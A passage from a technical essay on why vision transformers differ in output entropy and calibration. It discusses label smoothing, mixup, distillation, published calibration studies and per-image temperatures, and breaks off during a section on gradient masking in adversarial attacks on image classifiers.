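The ViTs have near-zero entropy and the T2T-ViTs have about 2 nats, a difference more likely due to training than to architecture, though the models differ in both. A classifier learns to reproduce the label distributions in its training data. The T2T-ViTs were trained on labels that assigned some probability to the wrong classes, while the ViTs probably were not.

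The architecture does not obviously explain the difference. After its merging steps, *Tokens-to-Token ViT* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) passes a 14 by 14 grid of tokens and one class token through 14 layers, normalises the final class token and computes the logits with a single linear layer. A plain ViT with 16-pixel patches ends in the same way. Multiplying the weights and biases of that linear layer by a constant has the same effect as changing the temperature, so either architecture can produce near-one-hot or diffuse outputs.

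The 2023 entropy histograms also look alike for the two T2T-ViTs, even though they use different attention in their merging steps. This suggests that the type of attention is not the cause. But because both models share the same training, the comparison cannot show whether T2T-ViT's architecture or its training is responsible.

### Two training recipes

Yuan and colleagues trained T2T-ViT on ImageNet alone, about 1.3 million images, for 310 epochs. They used three methods that produce soft targets.

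Label smoothing takes a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability away from the labelled class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. If $y$ is the one-hot label, the new target is

$$t_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

Mixup blends two training images pixel by pixel and their labels in the same ratio, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% truck gets the target 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights their labels by the area each image occupies.

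Yuan and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 and list values of 0.8 for mixup and 1.0 for CutMix. They label the last two as probabilities, but these are more likely parameters of the distributions from which the mixing ratio is drawn. Their code is built on the image-model library timm, which normally uses such values that way. If so, a CutMix value of 1.0 makes every ratio between 0 and 1 equally likely.

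Lemarchant and colleagues say their ViTs were pre-trained on JFT-300M, which is probably a mistake. Yuan and colleagues point out that JFT-300M is not publicly available, and Lemarchant and colleagues link to timm as the source of their ViTs. timm's Hugging Face page for the matching small model, *vit_small_patch16_224.augreg_in21k_ft_in1k*, is tagged with ImageNet-21k and the usual 1,000-class ImageNet. LibreYOLO repackages the same weights as *LibreViTs-cls* and describes them as pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on the 1,000 classes.

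The parameter counts fit this account. Hugging Face's *Model card for vit_tiny_patch16_224.augreg_in21k* lists 9.7 million parameters for the ImageNet-21k version of the tiny model. About 4.2 million of them belong to an output layer for 21,843 classes. Replacing that layer with one for 1,000 classes leaves 5.7 million, the number Lemarchant and colleagues list for ViT-T/16.

The names of the weight files include some of the training settings. For the pre-trained ViT-S/16, Hugging Face's *Vision Transformer* gives a file name containing `i21k-300ep` and `aug_light1`, which means 300 epochs on ImageNet-21k with mild random image distortions but no mixup. A copy of timm's source code on cfanz.cn shows the same `light1` setting for ViT-S/32 and `aug_none` for ViT-T/16. If Lemarchant and colleagues used these weights, the two small models were pre-trained with distorted images and the tiny model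 without them, yet all three have near-zero entropy. Distorting images without softening their labels therefore does not seem to be enough to make outputs diffuse.

| | T2T-ViT-14 | ViT-S/16, probable checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | none | ImageNet-21k, 14 million images, 300 epochs |
| Training on the 1,000 classes | 310 epochs from scratch | fine-tuning |
| Label smoothing | 0.1 | not recorded in the file name |
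| Mixup | 0.8 | none in pre-training |
| CutMix | 1.0 | not recorded in the file name |

The two gaps in the last column matter because fine-tuning trains a new output layer, and the labels used then most directly influence the final logits. One-hot labels are the most natural reading of the file names, but the names do not rule out label smoothing during fine-tuning. The amount of data also differs. Three hundred epochs of 14 million images make 4.2 billion image presentations, about ten times as many as in all of T2T-ViT's training.

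### The best output for each target

With cross-entropy loss, the best output for an image is the average of its training targets. If that average is $\bar t$, the expected loss for an output $p$ is $-\sum_k \bar t_k \ln p_k$. This is smallest when $p = \bar t$, where it equals the entropy of $\bar t$.

For label smoothing of 0.1 with 1,000 classes, the labelled class has a target of $0.9 + 0.0001 = 0.9001$, and each of the other 999 has 0.0001. The entropy is

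$$-0.9001\ln 0.9001 - 999 \times 0.0001\,\ln 0.0001 = 0.095 + 0.920 = 1.01 \text{ nats}$$

Nine tenths of this entropy comes from the 999 wrong classes, although they share only 10% of the probability. The logit gap at the optimum is $\ln(0.9001/0.0001) = 9.1$.

One-hot labels have no such optimum. Suppose the correct class leads all the others by the same gap $g$. The losses with one-hot and smoothed labels are

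$$L_{\text{one-hot}} = \ln\bigl(1 + 999\,e^{-g}\bigr), \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \ln\bigl(1 + 999\,e^{-g}\bigr) + 0.0999\,g$$

The one-hot loss keeps falling as the gap $g$ grows, so no finite gap is optimal. Label smoothing adds a term proportional to $g$. The slope of the smoothed loss with respect to $g$ is $m - 0.9001$, where $m$ is the maximum probability, so widening the gap lowers the loss until $m$ reaches 0.9001 and raises it after that.

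| Logit gap | Maximum probability | Entropy (nats) | Loss, one-hot label | Loss, smoothed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.523 | 3.98 | 0.648 | 1.347 |
| 9.1 | 0.900 | 1.01 | 0.105 | 1.015 |
| 12 | 0.994 | 0.08 | 0.006 | 1.205 |
| 15 | 0.9997 | 0.005 | 0.0003 | 1.499 |

Training on one-hot labels ends after finitely many steps, which limits the gap between logits, as does weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at each step. How close the entropy gets to zero therefore depends on the length of training and the strength of the decay as well as on the labels. Even with one-hot labels, entropy may not be near zero on images the model finds ambiguous, because the average target for such images includes several classes.

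Mixing two images of different classes raises the entropy of the target further:

| Mixing ratio | Entropy without smoothing (nats) | Entropy with smoothing of 0.1 (nats) | Largest target, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.900 |
| 90/10 | 0.33 | 1.31 | 0.810 |
| 70/30 | 0.61 | 1.56 | 0.630 |
| 50/50 | 0.69 | 1.64 | 0.450 |

If every ratio is equally likely, the average entropy of the smoothed targets is about 1.46 nats.

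These values do not apply directly to ordinary photographs. A network that could infer the mixing ratio from the image would treat an unmixed photograph as 100/0 and output the unmixed target, which has an entropy of 1.01 nats. Mixup and CutMix add entropy on clean images only if the network cannot tell exactly how an image was mixed, or if it learns to divide probability between classes and does so on unmixed images too. The ratio is particularly hard to infer with CutMix, because the pasted rectangle may contain only grass or sky while the label still assigns probability to the class of the image it came from.

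### Accounting for the 2 nats

The 2 nats of output entropy observed for T2T-ViTs is more than the entropy of any target they were trained on, which is at most 1.64 nats, so soft targets cannot be the whole cause. The other cause is uncertainty about the class. For example, when an image is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, the best output is the average of their smoothed targets. This average has an entropy of 1.64 nats, compared with 1.01 for each target alone.

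More generally, let $q$ be the model's distribution over classes before smoothing. A model that has learned smoothed labels perfectly outputs $p = 0.9\,q + 0.1\,u$, where $u$ is uniform over the 1,000 classes. Its entropy satisfies

$$H(p) \le 1.02 + 0.9\,H(q)$$

and comes close to this limit when $q$ is concentrated on a few classes. To reach 2 nats, $H(q)$ has to be at least 1.09, roughly an even choice among three classes. That is a lot of uncertainty for a model that is right on more than 81% of images.

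An evaluation log in Yuan and colleagues' code repository can be used to estimate the model's uncertainty. It lists an average validation loss of 0.826 and an accuracy of 81.5% for T2T-ViT-14 with Performer attention, which is probably the model that Lemarchant and colleagues call T2T-ViT-p. This loss must be the ordinary NLL, computed with one-hot labels, because the loss with smoothed labels cannot fall below 1.01.

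If smoothing were the model's only departure from calibration, the NLL would be about $H(q) - \ln 0.9$. That gives an average $H(q)$ of $0.826 - 0.105 = 0.72$ nats, about the uncertainty of an even choice between two classes. The expected output entropy is then

$$1.02 + 0.9 \times 0.72 \approx 1.7 \text{ nats}$$

So label smoothing and ordinary class uncertainty together explain roughly 1.7 of the 2 nats. Mixup and CutMix may account for the remaining 0.3. But Lemarchant and colleagues give the entropy only as "approx. 2", and if that is the middle of a histogram rather than its average, there may be little left to explain.

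The validation loss also suggests that the diffuse outputs are under-confident, which the histograms alone could not establish. The NLL minus the entropy is about $0.83 - 2 = -1.2$ nats, and a calibrated model would not have such a large negative gap. Smoothing alone would produce a gap of about $-0.8$ nats, mostly because it puts probability on hundreds of classes that are hardly ever correct. It would also reduce the average confidence to nine tenths of the accuracy, so a model with 81.5% accuracy would have a confidence of about 0.73 and a signed calibration error of +0.08.

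Temperature scaling would remove much of this entropy. At the temperature that minimizes the NLL, the average entropy equals the NLL, which is no higher than at $T = 1$. Fitting the temperature on these same images would therefore reduce T2T-ViT-14's average entropy to at most 0.83 nats without changing its accuracy. More than half of its entropy at $T = 1$ comes from the scale and shape that training gave the logits and does not reflect how well the model can tell the classes apart.

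The ViTs allow no similar calculation without their validation loss, so their near-zero entropy could be either justified or excessive.

### Switching soft targets on and off

In 2021, Yuan and colleagues came close to testing the role of soft targets directly. They trained T2T-ViT-14 with the full recipe, then retrained it several times, leaving out one method each time.

| T2T-ViT-14 trained | Accuracy (%) |
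|---|---|
| with the full recipe | 81.5 |
| without label smoothing | 81.3 |
| without mixup | 81.2 |
| without CutMix | 80.6 |

They report accuracy but not entropy, confidence or calibration error. Accuracy falls only slightly without label smoothing, but the model may become much more confident. If the calculation above is right, removing smoothing with $H(q)$ unchanged should lower the output entropy from about 1.7 to about 0.7 nats. The measured value might be somewhat higher because Mixup and CutMix would still be in use.

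The same paper contains the models needed to test the architecture separately, because Yuan and colleagues also applied their training scheme to plain ViTs and convolutional ResNets for a fair comparison of accuracy. Their plain ViT-S/16, a larger network than the one in the 2023 experiment, reached 78.1% accuracy. A version of T2T-ViT-14 without the token-merging module reached 79.5%, and one with convolutions in place of that module reached 80.8%. All of these models should have diffuse outputs if training sets the entropy, whereas removing the token-merging module should lower entropy if that module is responsible. The plain models' lower accuracy would probably raise their entropy a little anyway, so a fair comparison would also need the NLL.

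Experiments on convolutional networks do measure confidence. In *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement* (2021), Singh, Bay and colleagues examined regularisation methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. They built on work from 2019, when Müller and colleagues associated label smoothing with better calibration and Thulasidasan and colleagues did the same for mixup.

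Singh and colleagues split the label-smoothing loss into two parts, which for a smoothing of $\varepsilon$ are

$$L = (1-\varepsilon)\,(-\ln p_y) + \varepsilon \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (-\ln p_k)$$

The left term is the ordinary loss on the correct class $y$. The right term is smallest when every class has probability $1/K$, whatever the image shows, so it lowers confidence on easy and hard images alike. They place two other methods in the same group. Pereyra and colleagues' 2017 method adds a reward for high output entropy to the loss, and focal loss gives less weight to images the model already classifies confidently.

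Lowering confidence improves calibration only while a model is over-confident. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so reducing confidence lowers ECE until the two are equal. Singh and colleagues checked this condition with 100 bins and found that confidence was at least as high as accuracy in 80 bins for networks trained on ImageNet and in 95 for networks trained on CIFAR-100. The validation loss suggests that smoothing has already made T2T-ViT-14 under-confident, in which case more smoothing would make its calibration worse.

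They also found that label smoothing can lower ECE while making confidence a worse guide to which predictions are correct. In one example, ECE fell from 4.80% to 3.93%, but the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) also fell, from 90% to 78%. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% would be no better than chance.

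Singh and colleagues report that many of the methods they tested, including label smoothing and mixup, show this trade-off, and that most still show it when the test images differ naturally from the training images. They explain that lowering confidence everywhere brings the confidence of correct and incorrect predictions closer together. Anyone using entropy to flag doubtful images therefore has reason to check how a model was trained before choosing a threshold. An entropy of 1.7 nats may be routine for a model trained with label smoothing but may indicate a doubtful prediction from one trained on one-hot labels.

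These experiments are evidence that soft targets cause a change in confidence, because they compare the same architecture trained with and without soft targets. They do not show how large the change is in a vision transformer.

### Distillation and binary cross-entropy

Distillation trains a small "student" network on the outputs of a larger "teacher". If the loss gives weight $w$ to the teacher's output $t$ and the rest to the one-hot label $y$, the best output for the student is

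$$p = (1-w)\,y + w\,t$$

At $w = 0.5$, a teacher that gives the labelled class a probability of 0.7 produces a target of 0.85 for that class. Unlike label smoothing, distillation can place the remaining probability on plausible alternatives, such as similar breeds of dog, which produces less entropy than spreading it evenly over the other 999 classes. If the teacher's outputs are near-one-hot, the student's targets will be too.

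Some distillation methods use only the teacher's top class. If the teacher agrees with the label, the average of the two targets is one-hot. If it disagrees and both have equal weight, the average is split evenly between two classes and has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Yuan and colleagues found that distillation raised the accuracy of their small T2T-ViT-7 from 71.7% to 73.1%, and that of T2T-ViT-12 from 76.5% to 77.4%. They did not measure its effect on entropy.

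Binary cross-entropy changes the loss instead of the labels. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and turns each logit $z_k$ into its own probability, $1/(1+e^{-z_k})$, so the probabilities need not sum to one. If the user later applies a softmax to the same logits, the output can differ considerably from the training target.

For the same smoothed target, with 0.9001 for the labelled class and 0.0001 for each of the others, the best logits under binary cross-entropy are 2.20 and −9.21. The gap between them is 11.4, compared with 9.1 under softmax cross-entropy. Applying a softmax to these logits gives the top class a probability of 0.989 and the output an entropy of only 0.14 nats, so training with binary cross-entropy would produce much more confident outputs from the same targets.

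This result depends heavily on very small probabilities. Suppose training leaves each wrong class at 0.0025 instead of 0.0001. The top class still has a probability of 0.9 on its own yes-or-no question, but the 999 small errors add up in the softmax, which lowers the top class's probability to 0.78 and raises the output entropy to about 2.0 nats. Binary cross-entropy can therefore produce low-entropy or high-entropy outputs, and only measurements on trained models can show which is typical.

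### One architecture, two recipes

The decisive test would be to train the same vision transformer once with one-hot labels and once with soft targets, keep everything else the same, and compare output entropy. Neither Lemarchant and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues report this comparison. The mathematics and experiments on convolutional networks strongly support the explanation based on training targets, but it remains an inference for these two families.

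Pre-training is the main alternative explanation for the ViTs' lower entropy. The ViTs were probably pre-trained on 14 million additional images, which could lower entropy by making the models better at telling classes apart, even if both families had used the same labels. A full test would therefore train a plain ViT and a T2T-ViT of similar size from scratch on ImageNet, each with and without soft targets.

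A version that needs less compute could fine-tune the ImageNet-21k weights of ViT-S/16 twice, with label smoothing of 0 and 0.1. Successful training with the smoothed labels should give an entropy of about 1 nat, even on images that the model can classify unambiguously. If the smoothed version still had near-zero entropy, that would be strong evidence against the explanation from training targets.

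## Calibration measured across generations of image models

Soft targets may explain why T2T-ViTs have higher entropy than ViTs, but whether the near-one-hot ViTs are over-confident depends on how often their confident predictions are right, which Lemarchant and colleagues did not report. Other researchers have measured the calibration of models they call "ViT" and found some over-confident, some under-confident, and one that gave no prediction a probability above 0.99. Most of these conflicting results can be explained by differences in which checkpoint, or saved set of trained weights, each group tested.

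### The 2021 survey

After Guo and colleagues' work in 2017, many researchers expected larger and more accurate networks to be worse calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) checked this on 180 models from 16 families. It fitted temperatures on 10,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and measured ECE on the other 40,000, using 100 bins with equal numbers of images.

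ViTs were among the best-calibrated models, both before and after temperature scaling. A small ViT with 80.6% accuracy had an ECE of 0.010, and a large one with 88.2% accuracy had an ECE of 0.017. These values are close to the lowest the method can measure, because the observed accuracy in a bin of 400 images differs by chance from the true accuracy $p$ by about $0.8\sqrt{p(1-p)/400}$ on average. A perfectly calibrated model with 80.6% accuracy could therefore have an expected ECE of up to 0.016.

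The paper also considers a user who can reject a low-confidence prediction for a fixed penalty. The large ViT incurred a lower total penalty than the small one at every rejection penalty and rejection rate tested, because its higher accuracy outweighed its slightly higher ECE.

Minderer and colleagues tested whether pre-training explains good calibration by comparing ResNets pre-trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the 50-layer version had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. They concluded that the amount of pre-training could not explain the differences between model families and suggested that architecture was important. But temperature scaling removes any average over- or under-confidence, so this result does not rule out pre-training as a cause of the ViTs' low entropy at $T=1$.

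Most of the models in the survey were slightly over-confident on ordinary ImageNet images. The clear exception was EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a family of convolutional networks that was strongly under-confident and the only family in the analysis trained with label smoothing. In a follow-up experiment that trained another EfficientNet with different amounts of smoothing, smoothing lowered the network's confidence. Some smoothing gave the lowest ECE before temperature scaling, but after scaling, the network trained without it was best calibrated on both clean and corrupted images. ResNets behaved similarly.

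### Supervised models and CLIP

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) compared a vision transformer, DeiT3-B/16, with ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. DeiT3-B/16 has the same architecture as ViT-B/16 but a newer training recipe. Both models were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, and both had an accuracy of 85.5%.

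They also tested CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions and can classify a picture by comparing it with the class names. The table gives ECE on ImageNet and on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

| Model | ImageNet, base size | ImageNet, large size | ImageNet-R, base size | ImageNet-R, large size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, supervised | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
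| DeiT3, supervised | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.037 |
| ConvNeXt, CLIP | 0.085 | 0.017 | 0.141 | 0.080 |
| ViT, CLIP | 0.073 | 0.030 | 0.133 | 0.094 |

Vishniakov and colleagues describe the supervised models as slightly under-confident and the CLIP models as over-confident. Supervised ConvNeXt had a lower ECE than DeiT3 on both datasets at all four model sizes they compared. This limits the 2021 survey's suggestion that transformers are well calibrated because of their architecture, since the survey compared them with older convolutional networks.

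Whether CLIP is better calibrated than supervised models depends on the checkpoint. On ImageNet, the large CLIP models have lower ECEs than the large supervised models with the same architecture, while at base size the supervised models have lower ECEs. The base-size CLIP models were trained on 400 million captioned images and the large ones on 2 billion, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of training data. Still, the large models show that training on captions need not produce poor calibration on ImageNet. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues also found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, using OpenAI's original weights.

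### Accurate but under-confident

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found much larger under-confidence in some newer models. They tested six checkpoints from the timm library. Three were older designs (ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and a Swin transformer), and the others were ConvNeXt-B, BEiT and EVA. BEiT and EVA are transformers pre-trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, then fine-tuned on labelled images.

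The evaluation used 90% of the ImageNet validation set for testing and the rest for recalibration, and computed expected calibration error (ECE) over 15 equally filled bins. ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy but had an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. ViT was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated before scaling, with an ECE of 0.038 that fell to 0.021 afterward. Most of ConvNeXt's calibration error therefore came from the scale of its logits.

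Hekler and colleagues report that ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA were under-confident on ordinary ImageNet images, whereas older models were typically over-confident. If nearly all of the calibration error runs in one direction, average confidence was about 0.77 for ConvNeXt and 0.86 for ViT. Label smoothing of 0.1, with no other miscalibration, would give a model with ConvNeXt's accuracy an average confidence of $0.9 \times 0.862 = 0.776$. Smoothing could therefore explain nearly all of ConvNeXt's shortfall in confidence. The researchers list architecture, pre-training data, augmentation and regularisation as possible causes of the under-confidence, but did not test any of them.

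Extra pre-training data alone cannot be the cause, because their ViT was also pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. The ConvNeXt architecture alone cannot account for an ECE of 0.094 either, because Vishniakov and colleagues measured 0.025 on a ConvNeXt-B trained on the same sequence of datasets. A third study, *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2023), measured 0.036 on a ConvNeXt with 83.5% accuracy. All three studies found under-confidence, but the ECE varied almost fourfold. The accuracies also differ, so the studies probably used three different sets of weights. Differences in fine-tuning could plausibly explain the variation, but nobody has confirmed this.

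### Why calibration error can fall on harder images

Hekler and colleagues repeated the measurements on 97 variants of ImageNet. Ninety-five came from ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. The other two were ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected with the original procedure, and ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

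As the corruptions became more severe, ECE rose for the three older models but fell for the newer ones, even though every model became less accurate. On ImageNet-V2, the older models' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher than on ordinary ImageNet, while the newer models' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower.

The decrease can occur without the newer models recognising harder images more reliably. A distribution shift, which is any systematic difference between training and test images, usually lowers accuracy more than confidence. This makes an over-confident model more over-confident, but it brings an under-confident model closer to calibration because accuracy drops towards the model's already low confidence.

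This also explains how recalibration can do harm. Let $g$ be the signed calibration error, accuracy minus confidence, and suppose recalibration raises average confidence by $r$. The new signed error is $g - r$, which is larger in absolute value than the old one exactly when

$$g < \frac{r}{2}$$

Recalibration on clean images sets $r$ equal to the signed error on those images. If $r$ stays about the same on shifted images, recalibration makes calibration worse once the shift has removed more than half of the original under-confidence. The invented numbers below illustrate this with $r = 0.09$.

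| Images | Accuracy | Confidence | Signed error | Confidence, recalibrated | Signed error, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.86 | 0.77 | +0.09 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Moderate shift | 0.72 | 0.67 | +0.05 | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| Severe shift | 0.50 | 0.48 | +0.02 | 0.57 | −0.07 |

In the last row, the original model is still slightly under-confident, but recalibration more than triples its error. ConvNeXt also remained under-confident under severe shifts, and recalibrating it on ordinary ImageNet images raised its ECE on ImageNet-A. For EVA, recalibration worsened calibration even on ImageNet-V2. At the two highest levels of corruption, temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034, and three methods more flexible than temperature scaling also increased it.

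Recalibrating an over-confident model lowers its confidence, which is also the correction needed under distribution shift. So ResNet and ViT improved on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, though less on ImageNet-A, the harder set. Temperature scaling hardly changed Swin's calibration on clean or shifted images, and the study does not establish why.

Minderer and colleagues described the same effect in 2021 for the under-confident EfficientNets, whose ECE also fell as corruption increased. They warned that such models happen to be calibrated for a particular level of shift and are not better calibrated in general. After temperature scaling on clean images, ECE rose with corruption for these models too.

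That warning also applies to the newer models, but under-confidence does not fully explain their lower ECE. Hekler and colleagues found that the newer models had lower ECE than the older ones even after recalibration and under severe shifts, and they recommend ConvNeXt partly for this reason. This result supports the recommendation better than the fall in uncalibrated ECE does, because a model could achieve that fall just by being under-confident.

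Their medical experiments suggest that the unusual pattern comes from training. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT, ViT and ResNet on four sets of medical images, ranging from 780 breast ultrasounds to about 109,000 retinal scans. When they corrupted images of skin lesions, ECE rose as accuracy fell for all four models, including the two whose ECE had fallen on ImageNet.

Hekler and colleagues attribute the ImageNet pattern mainly to pre-training on large amounts of similar data. But the medical models also started from pre-trained weights, so the new labels and output layer could also explain why the pattern disappeared. Architecture still mattered in one respect, since the two convolutional networks were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four medical datasets.

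### Which ViT each study tested

The name "ViT" covers models that differ in size, training data and training recipe. The ECEs in the table are not exactly comparable because the studies use different binning methods and images.

| Study | Model called ViT | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minderer and colleagues, 2021 | ViTs with heavy supervised pre-training | 80.6 to 88.2 | 0.010 to 0.017 | most models in the survey slightly over-confident |
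| Ao and colleagues, 2023 | ViT from timm | 83.3 | 0.022 | slightly over-confident |
| Vishniakov and colleagues, 2024 | DeiT3-B/16, ImageNet-21k | 85.5 | 0.043 | slightly under-confident |
| Vishniakov and colleagues, 2024 | CLIP ViT-B/16, 400 million captioned images | 67.0 | 0.073 | over-confident |
| Hekler and colleagues, 2025 | ViT-B/16 from timm, ImageNet-21k | 81.8 | 0.038 | over-confident |

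Ao and colleagues write that ViTs and their variants tend to be under-confident, but in their own results the plain ViT is slightly over-confident. Their score subtracts accuracy from confidence, so a positive value means over-confidence, the reverse of the signed calibration error. The score is +0.393 for ViT, −3.354 for Swin, −2.477 for DeiT (a ViT with a more data-efficient training recipe) and −2.292 for BEiT. It also weights each class by how many others err in the same direction, so only its sign is easy to interpret. This difference between the plain ViT and its variants may be why Kim and colleagues (2022), who included Swin, report that transformers are not over-confident.

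Whether Swin is classified as over-confident or under-confident also depends on the checkpoint. Hekler and colleagues group their Swin, a variant called Swin-S3-B trained on ImageNet alone, with the over-confident models. Ao and colleagues' Swin was clearly under-confident, with an ECE of 0.087.

The ViT with no predictions above 0.99 is a ViT-L/16 from torchvision, the image library of the PyTorch project. Tao, Dong and Xu (2024), in *Feature Clipping for Uncertainty Calibration*, counted its confident predictions on ImageNet and compared them with those of a ResNet-50. Subtracting successive counts gives the accuracy within each range of confidence:

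| Confidence | ResNet-50, images | ResNet-50, correct (%) | ViT-L/16, images | ViT-L/16, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 900 | 77.8 | 3,365 | 89.2 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 805 | 86.3 | 3,477 | 97.4 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 1,461 | 92.6 | 44 | 100 |
| Above 0.99 | 3,226 | 98.4 | 0 | – |

ResNet-50 is over-confident in every row, since its accuracy is below the lowest confidence in that row's range. ViT-L/16 is under-confident between 0.90 and 0.95, where 97.4% of its predictions are right. The paper reports 50,000 images, but the table includes fewer than 7,000 for either model. That seems too few for models this accurate, so the counts may come from a smaller sample, in which case the percentages of correct predictions would still be valid.

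Tao and colleagues take these counts as a sign that transformers suffer much less from over-confidence than convolutional networks. The sharp drop above 0.95 may instead come from label smoothing. With smoothing of about 0.1, a model learns to give even the easiest images a confidence near 0.90, and small errors in training would push some of them slightly higher. Tao and colleagues do not describe how the model was trained. Its ECE was 0.052, so it was not well calibrated despite the absence of near-one-hot outputs.

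The ViT-B/16 that Hekler and colleagues tested is the best available comparison for the ViTs with near-one-hot outputs that Lemarchant and colleagues studied. It is larger, but it comes from the same library and was probably trained on the same sequence of datasets. On clean images, its estimated average confidence was 0.86 and its accuracy was 81.8%, which indicates mild over-confidence. That average confidence is also consistent with the long tail inferred from the entropy histogram of Lemarchant and colleagues' ViT-S/16.

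A model's lowest-entropy predictions are not necessarily its most over-confident. ResNet-50's predictions with confidence above 0.99 are nearly one-hot but only slightly over-confident. Its calibration error is larger for confidence between 0.80 and 0.99, where the entropy can be several times as high.

### A separate temperature for each image

Temperature scaling uses the same temperature for every image, although a model may be over-confident on some and under-confident on others. *Calibration Attention* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026) computes a separate temperature for each image. A small two-layer network takes the final class token and outputs a positive number $s$, and the model divides the logits by $s$ before the softmax.

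This extra part adds less than 0.1% to the number of parameters, and $s$ starts at about 1, so the model initially behaves as it would without it. Liang and colleagues train it together with the rest of the model. To the usual cross-entropy they add a small multiple of the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label. The fairest comparison is with models trained on the same loss but without the extra part. On CIFAR-100, the ECEs in percent were:

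| Model | Without | With | Without, after one global temperature | With, after one global temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 6.89 | 4.09 | 3.49 | 1.49 |
| DeiT-S | 5.46 | 2.88 | 3.86 | 0.86 |
| Swin-S | 4.59 | 1.51 | 2.51 | 1.51 |

The last two columns are the most informative because a global temperature has already corrected most of the average over- or under-confidence. The models with image-specific temperatures still have lower ECEs there, which suggests that the class token contains information about a prediction's reliability that a single temperature cannot use.

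Because the calibration loss also changes the rest of the network, the experiment does not show that an ordinary ViT's class token contains the same information. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose too, from 59.2% to 63.6% for ViT, so the features had changed. Training a small network on the frozen features of an ordinary ViT would test this more directly.

Whether the class token or the average of the patch tokens gives better calibration depends on the model and dataset. For ViT on CIFAR-100, the patch average gave an ECE of 2.46%, compared with 4.76% for the class token in the same comparison and 8.25% in the main results. DeiT-S was also better calibrated with the patch average on CIFAR-100, but both models were worse calibrated with it on CIFAR-10. For Swin-S on CIFAR-100, the class-token version was clearly better.

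Some of Liang and colleagues' results are worse with image-specific temperatures, although they describe the improvement as consistent. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the ECE of a ViT trained with the Brier score rose from 4.44% to 9.18% before global scaling. With a variant of focal loss, it rose from 2.45% to 13.57%. The models are also weak by current standards, with the baseline transformers reaching 66% to 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% for Tao and colleagues' ResNet-50.

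The ImageNet test, which used only Swin-S, is closer to practical use. Adding image-specific temperatures to the same loss reduced ECE from 4.95% to 1.25% and raised accuracy from 76.80% to 79.68%. A form of label smoothing that penalises only large logit gaps came close without these temperatures, with an ECE of 1.95% and an accuracy of 77.18%.

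## Saturated probabilities and attacks that fail for numerical reasons

Temperature scaling does not change the predicted class, but it can change the measured robust accuracy. FGSM and PGD take their direction from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which can round to zero when the output is close to one-hot, a form of gradient masking.

### The cross-entropy gradient

For an image of class $y$, the loss is

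$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p_y = -z_y + \ln\sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \neq y)$$

and the chain rule carries this back to the pixels:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,\nabla_x z_k$$

Every term shrinks as $p_y$ approaches 1. With two classes, the expression simplifies to $(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x(z_k - z_y)$, so in exact arithmetic confidence changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

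FGSM and PGD with a per-pixel limit use only the sign of each gradient entry, so an entry of $10^{-30}$ moves a pixel as far as an entry of 1. But an entry that has rounded to zero has a sign of zero and doesn't move its pixel. If every entry is zero, PGD never leaves its random starting point, and the reported robust accuracy is only the accuracy on slightly noisy images.

### One image at four scales

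Suppose a two-class model gives an image a logit gap of 2 in favour of the correct class. Multiplying all logits by 4, 9 or 60 produces gaps of 8, 18 and 120. The last two columns show the two gradient terms in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Gap | Entropy (nats) | Exact $1-p_y$ | Computed $p_y-1$ | Computed $p_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.365 | 0.119 | −0.119 | 0.119 |
| 8 | 0.003 | $3.4\times10^{-4}$ | $-3.4\times10^{-4}$ | $3.4\times10^{-4}$ |
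| 18 | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ | 0 | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ |
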